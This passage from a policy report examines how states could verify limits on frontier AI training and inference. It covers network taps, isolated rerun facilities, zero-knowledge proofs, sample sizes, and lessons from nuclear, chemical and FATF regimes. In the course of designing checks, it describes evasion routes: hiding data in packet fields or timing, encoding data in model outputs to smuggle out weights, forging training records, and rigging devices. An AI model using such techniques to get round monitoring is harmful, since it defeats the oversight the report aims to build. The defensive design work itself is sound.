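4. The host feeds that traffic into an isolated group of computers in the same data center, with whatever they need to repeat the work, such as the model's weights.
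5. The computers compare the traffic with the hashes, repeat the calculation and look for a breach. Only the verdict leaves.

The hashes commit the host to its records in advance. If the host changes a record after learning that inspectors have chosen it, the record will no longer match its hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, a simple piece of fused glass fiber, gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends out. The host calculates the same hashes, so it would notice any extra message. In the isolated facility, the host, the inspecting state and a third party each provide a computer, and nothing leaves unless all three results match.

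The host could also try to hide messages in its traffic, for example in unused parts of data packets or in the pauses between them. A device would overwrite the unused parts and release the packets on a fixed schedule. Some parts of the packets must contain random numbers for security, so each side would supply half of the randomness and neither could control the result.

The model's answers are a more serious route for leaks. Language models often choose words partly by chance, and chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so rerunning the model may not reproduce an answer exactly. If the check tolerates small differences, the host can use them to encode hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. This assumes that every chip is busy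 and the host controls every answer.

Exact reruns would close the leak. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that they are feasible for inference if the host records details such as how many requests the chips handled together. A critic in the online discussion of the proposal eventually agreed, but expected exact reruns of training to be much harder.

Network taps look affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at a data center's boundary would add less than 0.01 percent to its upfront cost. Taps on the much busier links inside would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, even if they only sampled the traffic. The German stock exchange already uses similar devices to record trading.

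Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device, but as of June 2026 they had not tested the full design on hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, and a typical link at the edge of a data center carries about 2,500 times as much. However, they cite existing equipment that does similar work at full speed.

A tap at the boundary also can't stop a secret training run inside, though it makes the resulting model hard to get out. The design focuses on data centers that serve users. To check a limit on training, inspectors would probably also need taps on the internal links or some way to rerun the training.

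### A data center that both sides trust

States could also do the reruns in one shared facility instead of an isolated room at every site. Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that combines simple recording hardware in each state's data centers with a neutral data center that both sides oversee. The hardware would record commitments to the host's work as the host ran it in its own data centers. Later, the host would bring selected data to the neutral center, where computers would check the data against the commitments and run the agreed tests.

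Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of such a facility. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers, so the host couldn't rig them. The host would control the room around them, block radio signals, and make sure nobody left with a storage device.

The inspecting state may need the host's type of chip to repeat the work exactly, even if it suspects that the chip is rigged. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that a small trusted computer give the suspect chip the inputs but withhold the host's claimed result, so that the chip can't copy it. The trusted computer then compares the chip's result with the host's.

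In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun short stretches of training to check whether the records explained the fingerprints. This would prevent a developer from presenting records of a permitted run when its chips had been training something else.

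A developer might still be able to invent a convincing record of training that never happened, and Baker and colleagues want further tests to catch this. They would also use sensors to compare the declared work with the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. If the chips drew more power than the declared jobs needed, they might also be doing undeclared work. Precise measurements might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

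A single shared center would be easier to guard than dozens of isolated rooms, but the host would have to send its secrets there. A government might refuse to let the weights of a military model leave its territory, even encrypted.

Amodo is still building a pilot system for rerunning samples, and Harack estimated in April 2026 that a more complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. A pilot can show whether the reruns work, but rival governments would also have to agree on where to put the center and who could enter it.

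### How many records inspectors would check

Both kinds of facility could check a random sample of the host's records, using the same arithmetic as a spot check of a chip registry. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs break the rule, checking 300 independently chosen jobs would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one breach.

| Records checked | Chance of finding a breach if 1 percent break the rule | Chance if 0.1 percent break the rule |
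|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | Almost 100 percent | 95 percent |

Sampling works well against large training runs. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes up 29 percent of the chip time over 100 days. If each record covers an equal amount of chip time, ten random checks would catch the run about 97 percent of the time. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run takes up only 0.29 percent, so inspectors would need about 1,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it.

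Random checks work much less well against misuse, because a terrorist might need only a few requests. A company with 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day. Even if 300 random checks found nothing wrong, nearly 1 percent of them, or almost 170 million a day, could still break the rule.

The calculation assumes that the host can't predict which records inspectors will choose, and that inspectors recognize every breach they see. If they recognized only half, 300 checks would succeed about 78 percent of the time instead of 95. Most importantly, the calculation assumes the record is complete. As with the chip registry, sampling can't find anything the host left out, such as work on unregistered chips or results sent out through a hidden cable.

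False alarms are another difficulty. If one honest record in a thousand failed the check because of a technical fault, about a quarter of audits of 300 records would produce at least one false alarm. Inspectors might get used to them and overlook a real breach. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for testing to learn which faults are common and for an agreed procedure for investigating the rest, but leaves that procedure for later work.

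### Proofs that reveal no contents

In both kinds of facility, the host has to put its secrets into a computer that another state controls. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The host runs the calculation on its own computers and produces a proof, a file that shows the result is correct without revealing the private numbers behind it.

To make the proof, software turns the calculation into a very large set of equations that hold only if every step was correct. The host commits to its numbers, and the inspecting state can then test the equations at random points without seeing those numbers. An incorrect calculation would almost certainly fail the test. A company could therefore prove that an approved model produced a particular answer without showing anyone the weights.

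The main problem is the amount of computation that proofs require. In a test of a system called zkLLM, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes) to prove a single pass of about 2,000 text fragments through a model with 13 billion weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call the overhead of full proofs prohibitive. Their method requires less computation because the host commits to a record of the calculation's steps and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts. They tested it on a language model with 7 billion weights.

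Sampling makes full proofs more practical. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day at zkLLM's speed. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of the day's requests broke the rule. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof might take ten times as long.

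These figures are for inference, and proving a whole frontier training run would be far more demanding. Standard systems also reveal the basic design of a model, such as its number of layers. A proof covers only the calculation the host chose to prove, so inspectors would still need taps or some other way to learn about any other calculations.

### Spying, shutdowns and control

A government that installs a rival's recorder has to worry about what else the device can do. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple chips.

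Baker and colleagues suggest that all states use the same simple, published designs, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample. Splitters and duplicate computers would add further protection. But a computer in the isolated facility could still be rigged to fail deliberately, leaking one bit of information each time, so the states would also have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

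The host also has reason to worry about who chooses the tests that the isolated computers run. They could run new tests on old records, which would deter cheating because a cheat would have to fool software that doesn't exist yet. But a facility built to measure training runs could then be used to search customers' conversations. If both governments had to approve every program, the host could block such searches, but it could also block a test that it expected to fail.

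Some proposed chips and servers would go further and block forbidden work. They might need regular license renewals, so even chips at a hidden site would eventually stop working. However, whoever issued the licenses could shut down a rival's AI systems in a crisis.

Baker and colleagues describe one version in which several parties must approve a shutdown, and a milder one in which the host issues its own licenses from a known set of chips. In the milder version, the inspecting state can see the license requests but can't refuse them. The host would also keep backup licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage.

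Even devices that only record would concentrate information about the world's computing in a few hands, and a government could use them against its own companies. Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt most universities and small companies. Fewer would be exempt if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips and governments lowered the threshold in response.

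### Which costs would fall

For the host, the main benefit of technology that limits what inspectors see is disclosing less to its rivals. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, though the host would still have to accept a good deal of intrusion.

| Design | What the inspecting state receives | What the host still has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign records | Signed statements about the work | Permanent monitoring software on its chips |
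| Network taps and an isolated facility | Hashes and verdicts | Foreign devices that run all the time, sensors, and checks for hidden cables |
| A shared data center | Hashes and verdicts | Recording devices at home, and secrets in a building it only partly controls |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs, and usually the model's basic design | Some other check that the record is complete |

Outsiders would learn less, but the monitoring would be continuous and much of it would happen inside the host's facilities. Inspectors would spend less time reading code and more checking walls, cables and seals. A military that objects to foreigners on its bases might not consider this much of an improvement. The host might also have to keep customers' private questions it would otherwise have deleted, in case inspectors asked for them.

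Both governments would also depend on an answer they could not easily check. If the computers wrongly reported a breach, the host might be able to disprove this only by revealing the secrets the system was supposed to protect. A neutral third party could review the records, but the host would have to trust it with those secrets. The inspecting government would have to decide whether to accuse a rival of breaking a treaty when none of its own officials had seen the evidence.

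## Do earlier agreements show that limits on states need more intrusive checks?

No government has yet used these devices to check a rival's AI, but states have checked one another's promises about weapons, terrorism and money laundering for decades. In these agreements, limits on states have not always needed more intrusive checks than rules against private misuse. Both kinds of agreement include some with intrusive checks and some with light ones.

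| | Light checks | Heavy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against misuse by private actors | Resolution 1540 | Financial Action Task Force; UN counter-terrorism visits |
| Limits on states | Biological Weapons Convention; SALT I; the 1963 test ban | Nuclear safeguards; Chemical Weapons Convention; New START |

A check counts as heavy here if outsiders go to a country to test its government's claims against what they find there.

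### Misuse rules with heavy checks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Like Resolution 1540, its standards require governments to police private people, but FATF examines much more than the text of their laws.

According to *Mutual Evaluations*, FATF's president appoints a team of experts from other countries, and the country under review has no say in the choice. The team spends about four months comparing the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then visits to find out whether the laws work, which the country has to prove. The country can comment on the draft report but has no vote when FATF's members discuss it, and the other members can overrule the assessors only by consensus. FATF then publishes the report. FATF used to concentrate on whether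 countries had the laws, as the 1540 Committee still does, but experience showed that having them was not enough.

FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" after a year under observation (FATF, 2025). A listed country must commit to an action plan, and it can leave the list only after a successful on-site visit. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places in June 2026. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that four left the list on 30 October and none joined. That leaves 18. A separate blacklist names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

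Being on the grey list can lead foreign banks to examine a country's transactions more closely, which may add delays and costs, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire left the list in October after two years. FATF evaluates powerful countries too. It adopted reports on the United States and Mexico in October 2026 and planned to publish them in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. But a bad rating doesn't give a poor government the staff it needs to improve. FATF and its partners found low effectiveness in 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries.

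The UN's counter-terrorism visits are less intrusive. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to act against terrorism and its financing, and set up a committee to follow their progress. The committee's experts visit only with the host government's approval, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments*. In Austria, they discussed subjects such as counter-terrorism laws, met civil society groups, and inspected Vienna's airport and a prison, according to the committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts first comprehensive assessment visit to Austria*.

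By June 2026, the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee had made more than 220 visits to more than 122 states in about twenty years, according to its *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee’s assessment visit report public* (2026). That is about eleven visits a year, compared with the 1540 Committee's recent rate of four. The Counter-Terrorism Committee doesn't routinely publish its reports, although Hungary chose to release its own. Follow-up can be slow. Experts returned to North Macedonia in November 2026, fifteen years after their last visit, according to the committee's *News Articles* (2026).

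Neither body's visitors need a state's military secrets to check whether its bank supervisors, police and courts do their jobs. FATF's check is intrusive mainly because outsiders choose the assessors, judge the results and publish their conclusions. Inspectors who check limits on weapons have to get much closer to what a government wants to keep secret.

### Limits with heavy checks

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognized nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it is kept. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras.

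The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect any diversion of nuclear material large enough for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, though critics think a bomb might need much less. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the agency's target at a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

Safeguards at declared sites failed to expose Iraq's secret weapons program, which ran partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The program became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. States then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in a country, usually at 24 hours' notice. A state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way, for example at a neighboring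 site. Using these powers, the IAEA visited three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all of them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). Even so, it often can't rule out undeclared nuclear material. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still looking into whether there was any more.

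Safeguards can also break down in a conflict. The IAEA (2025) reports that it stopped verification in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the agency was still asking for access to those that were attacked and to Iran's stocks of enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for all its members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants, about 240 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

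The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory, and the suspected state cannot refuse. But under "managed access", that state can protect secrets unrelated to the convention by covering equipment, putting away papers, logging off computers and letting inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. It can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, although they can watch the exits in the meantime.

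No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use such inspection rights when a great power backs the violator. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, and Russia protected it diplomatically.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, but only at declared sites. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Each country also used satellites to look for undeclared missiles. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before stopping in 2020 because of the pandemic, and inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February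 2026.

### Limits with light checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

In the 1990s, members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and company secrets at risk without catching cheats. Daley adds that governments also disagreed over biodefense and export controls. He notes that the technology made agreement harder, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. The convention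 still has no standing system of verification. Its light checks are therefore poor evidence that limits on states don't need inspectors.

SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles and the defenses against them, is a better example. The Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage, so the two countries relied on satellites. This was workable because missile silos are large and stay in one place. Baker finds that the two countries later accused each other of breaches, but not massive ones.

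Their successors went further in 2002 and signed a treaty limiting deployed warheads that had no verification methods of its own. American intelligence concluded that it could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended. It expected Russia to comply anyway, because a larger arsenal would cost too much to maintain.

### The 1963 test ban

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley notes, they also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five inspections might not have been enough to secure a treaty.

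The inspections were mainly for underground tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the air from far away, partly by the radioactive particles they released. An underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, and scientists could not always tell the two apart with the instruments of the time. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have had to visit the site. The Soviet government worried that they would also use the visit to spy.

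No seismologist could say whether three visits or seven would be enough, because each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government would accept. American opponents of a ban pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but a cheat would also need suitable rock, a huge excavation and a way to hide the other signs of a test. Opponents assumed a cheat would manage all of this, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

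The talks failed to produce a complete ban. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It provided for no inspections and did not cover underground tests, which would have needed them. The Soviet Union went on testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

Baker finds no clear violation of the 1963 treaty, though the evidence is mixed on whether one of its members carried out a test in 1979. A 1996 treaty would also ban underground tests and allow on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed, but it is not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its network of about 300 sensors already operates and has detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

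### Four explanations

Whom a rule binds affects how it needs to be checked. A government that might be cheating is a poor source of evidence about itself, so the IAEA weighs plutonium instead of trusting a ministry's figures. But whom a rule binds can't explain why only some limits on states have inspectors, since all of them bind governments. It also can't explain why FATF checks a misuse rule so thoroughly. FATF does so because a government may pass good laws and then neglect to enforce them.

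How intrusive checks need to be also seems to depend on how much a state could gain from a secret breach. One hidden bomb could transform the position of a country that had none, so the IAEA looks for a few missing kilograms of nuclear material. A few extra warheads would have mattered much less to a country that already had 1,550, so New START could work with a small number of inspections. The American forecast about Russia in 2002 rested on the same reasoning. However, governments can misjudge what a rival hopes to gain. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union evidently thought they were worth having.

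The 1963 test ban treaty is the best evidence that visibility matters, because the same governments, dealing with the same weapons in the same year, banned only the tests that outsiders could detect from a distance. The comparison is imperfect because public fear of fallout gave governments another reason to ban atmospheric tests first. But SALT I also fits the visibility explanation.

How well states can observe an activity from outside helps predict whether they can limit it without inspectors, but it doesn't predict what they do when they can't see enough. In such cases, they have accepted inspections for nuclear material and chemical weapons, adopted a biological weapons ban they could not verify, and left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty.

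How often inspectors come depends mostly on how quickly the thing they check can change. The IAEA typically visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. FATF can take up to 18 months over one evaluation, perhaps because better bank supervision takes years to build. Late detection can still be useful. The United States first accused Russia of breaking a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the forbidden missile. Baker tentatively considers that adequate, because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of them another five years later.

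Of the four factors, visibility has the strongest support as an explanation of when inspectors need to enter a country's facilities. The gain from cheating helps explain how much doubt states will tolerate. Who might cheat matters mainly because it determines whether a government's own records can be trusted. The cases suggest that a limit on states needs intrusive checks when a breach would be valuable, quick and hard to see from outside, but they don't show that every limit does.

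Nine agreements can disprove a claim about all limits, but they cannot show how much weight each explanation deserves. SALT I, the test ban and New START are not independent cases, since all three involved Washington and Moscow. The sample also leaves out most of the agreements that governments gave up on because they couldn't verify them. And, as Baker acknowledges, violations that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

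Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a larger database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They found that the parties to two-party treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time. Their analysis does not compare limits on states with rules against misuse.

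### What this suggests for AI

A limit on frontier AI development would have most of the features that have made intrusive checks necessary. It would bind governments, and the gain from breaking it could be very large. Daley argues that a state expecting a lasting monopoly from a small lead would have little reason to accept any monitoring. Outsiders can see many large data centers, much as they could see missile silos. But they can't easily tell what the chips are doing, just as they can't easily tell what a factory's fermenter is making.

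Timing may be the hardest problem. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100 days on 29,000 chips, so an inspector who came once a month might catch it partway through. On 290,000 chips the run takes ten days, and a developer could start and finish it between visits. Wasil and colleagues want checks to give warning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage. Inspectors who find out only after the developer has copied the finished model will be too late to prevent that advantage.

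Baker is cautiously optimistic about limits on training that uses thousands of specialized chips. He thinks the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors have already handled, if engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and states start with a modest system they can expand. States have accepted comparable exposure before, as when the parties to START I told each other where their weapons were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting the chips would cost less than ten times as much as IAEA safeguards, and possibly less than the safeguards themselves.

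Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He compares each difficulty with a similar one that a nuclear system overcame, but an AI agreement would have to overcome all of them together. He also points out differences that make AI a harder case. Nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what a computer program does, and AI has no obvious counterpart to the uranium particles that revealed past activity in Iran. The nuclear powers had also seen what their weapons could do before they agreed to inspections.

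The nuclear record is least encouraging on hidden sites. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after a war. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies too, and countries without good ones would have to trust those that have them.

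Andersson Sundén and colleagues (2026) propose a new organization with three layers of checks. A global network would continuously monitor power use, chip exports, cloud services and data volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites when the network detected something odd or a member asked. An unexplained sign of heavy computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful state.

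Continuous monitoring would help detect training runs that finish between visits. The automatic trigger addresses a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the suspected state would still have to let inspectors in, and frequent false alarms could make it less willing to. Staffing would also be difficult, because international arms inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026 and leaves open how to set the triggers and guarantee access.

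They also warn that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Nuclear safeguards expanded much more slowly, covering only research reactors at first and later all of a state's declared facilities. The IAEA's members could approve some new techniques by majority vote, but each state had to separately accept the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access. In June 2025, thirty-four years after Iraq's program came to light, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements still had no Additional Protocol in force (IAEA 2025). An AI treaty that needed new ratifications whenever developers learned to train with fewer chips would soon become outdated.

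## How do sovereignty costs grow as the rules get stricter?

When outsiders check a rule by reading reports, a state does about the same paperwork whether it owns a million AI chips or none. Under a limit on frontier AI development, almost all inspections would take place in the few countries with large data centers. Stricter rules increase both burdens, but for different reasons, and the burdens fall on different people.

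### What drives the cost

The burden of reporting depends on how many states report and how many laws each must have. By Cupitt's count, Resolution 1540 contains more than 200 binding obligations, or at least 38,600 across the UN's 193 members. Ten new duties on AI misuse would apply to Fiji as well as the United States, adding 1,930 obligations across all members.

The same ten duties would be harder for a small government to carry out. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, points out that many developing countries are especially exposed to AI-enabled crime and misinformation but lack the capacity to regulate and enforce.

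Inspections under a development limit add up differently. A simple formula can illustrate this, although nobody can really put a number on a secret:

*Access cost = sites above the threshold × checks per site each year × what each check exposes*

The access cost of a rule depends on the number of sites, the number of visits to each and what each visit reveals. What a visit reveals depends in turn on the question inspectors ask and on what else happens at the site. The three factors multiply, so if a stricter rule doubles all of them, the access cost is eight times as high.

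### Which states would pay

In the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 chips for 100 days. Epoch AI's data on large AI data centers include 39 sites that were running in early June 2026, each with at least as much computing power as those chips. Thirty-five were in the United States, and China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal had one each. If inspectors visited each site once a month, they would make 420 visits a year to the United States and 12 to each of the other four countries.

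The real distribution is less lopsided, because these data leave out many sites. One is a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so the Huawei site has about 100,000, more than three times what the run needs.

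*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its data set and China 15 percent, while Britain, Germany and Japan had only marginal shares. These three would therefore host few inspections under a high threshold. But the data set covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*.

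More countries may soon have large AI clusters. In May 2025, Epoch AI listed plans for clusters of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, France, India and South Korea. If companies build them, these governments will have much more to lose from a development limit than they do now.

The country that admits the inspectors may not be the one whose secrets are at risk. For example, the Emirati company G42 owns a site under construction in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI will use. The Emirates would have to let inspectors in, but the code and weights inside could belong to an American company, so both governments might want a say in the terms of the visit.

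A state without a large cluster would have to pass all the laws a misuse rule requires, but would face almost no inspections under a development limit. Even so, a government that hopes to build its own frontier model could see the limit as a way to keep it behind.

### A threshold that has to fall

If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed to train a given model by about two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a fixed cap soon becomes too loose. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 3²), and the cap would have to fall to that level to keep blocking it. About 3,200 chips could do a training run of that size in 100 days, or about 880 chips in a year.

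Training also becomes cheaper because chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. With both trends combined, training the model would cost about a fifteenth as much after two years.

It is uncertain how fast efficiency improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has improved between twofold and sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, or about a 2.7-fold improvement a year (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3). These figures and the one Scher and Thiergart use all seem to come from the same 2024 study, so they don't independently confirm each other.

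*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It compares older models with newer ones that match them using less computing, and finds efficiency improvements of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable because there are so few models to compare.

Progress may also be less steady than an annual rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which most language models now use. A threshold might therefore work for several years and then become far too high after one discovery. If a developer kept the discovery secret, the treaty body wouldn't know to lower the threshold.

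The same paper finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years could be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. If small runs keep benefiting less, the threshold may fall more slowly once it is low.

### How many more sites inspectors would visit

The 39 sites running in June are all above the current threshold, so lowering it would add smaller sites. The number of these smaller sites is hard to estimate because public lists mostly leave them out.

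Epoch AI's list had 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, as projected earlier, about 28 million are outside the listed sites. Suppose those chips are spread evenly across size classes, so that sites with 100 to 1,000 chips hold as many in total as sites with 1,000 to 10,000, or sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The number of unlisted sites with at least *s* chips is then about 4.05 million × (1/*s* − 1/100,000).

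That assumption probably puts too many chips in small sites, since large companies own most of the world's supply. The last column of the table therefore assumes that only a tenth of the unlisted chips are spread this way and the rest are in large sites that inspectors would already visit. Both columns are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Additional sites if all unlisted chips are spread evenly | Additional sites if only a tenth are |
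|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 | 420 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 6-fold (high) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 4,900 | 490 |
| 10-fold (unreliable) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 290 | 14,000 | 1,400 |

With a threefold gain, inspectors would have between 110 and 1,100 more sites to check. At the upper end, the total would be similar to the roughly 1,300 facilities where the International Atomic Energy Agency worked in 2024. Uncertainty about where the chips are changes the result about tenfold, as does uncertainty about algorithms.

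Many of the new sites would probably belong to universities, smaller cloud companies and national research centers, some in countries that had no inspections before. A government might sign a treaty believing it applied only to American and Chinese companies, then find two years later that it also covered the computers its weather service or universities use for research.

The number of sites can also grow while the threshold stays the same. In the same Epoch AI data, 13 sites had at least 29,000 H100-equivalents in early June 2025, and three times as many did a year later. Some sites may have opened before their first entry in the data, so the true increase could be smaller.

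These estimates also assume that each run takes place at one site. Scher and Thiergart describe how a developer could divide a run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, a state that wanted to cheat could afford it. They think inspectors might need to monitor only the world's 50 largest data centers if everything goes well, but would more likely have to monitor much more.

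Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring at known sites to remain technically possible as thresholds fall, because inspectors check each chip individually. Monitoring would become more expensive, since more actors would have enough chips to break the rule. Their analysis leaves out political objections, so governments could still refuse a system that the two researchers consider feasible.

### Does the threshold really have to fall?

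That depends on what states fear. If they fear that a rival will build the most capable model, they can concentrate on whoever has the most chips. Better algorithms help large developers too, so the developer with the most computing power will often stay ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use 25 times as much in two years, and an agreement concerned only with the leaders could ignore sites with 3,200 chips.

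If states instead fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a deadly pathogen, the threshold has to fall as smaller models gain that ability. A model that can do this is dangerous even if more capable models exist. An agreement to prevent both kinds of danger would need a falling threshold.

States could also slow the fall by restricting research. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban some work on algorithms, because such work could improve models without larger training runs. It would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the ban worked, inspectors would have fewer small data centers to visit. But governments would have to define which ideas scientists may not pursue, which is much harder than counting chips, and question scientists about their work.

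### When misuse rules reach private citizens

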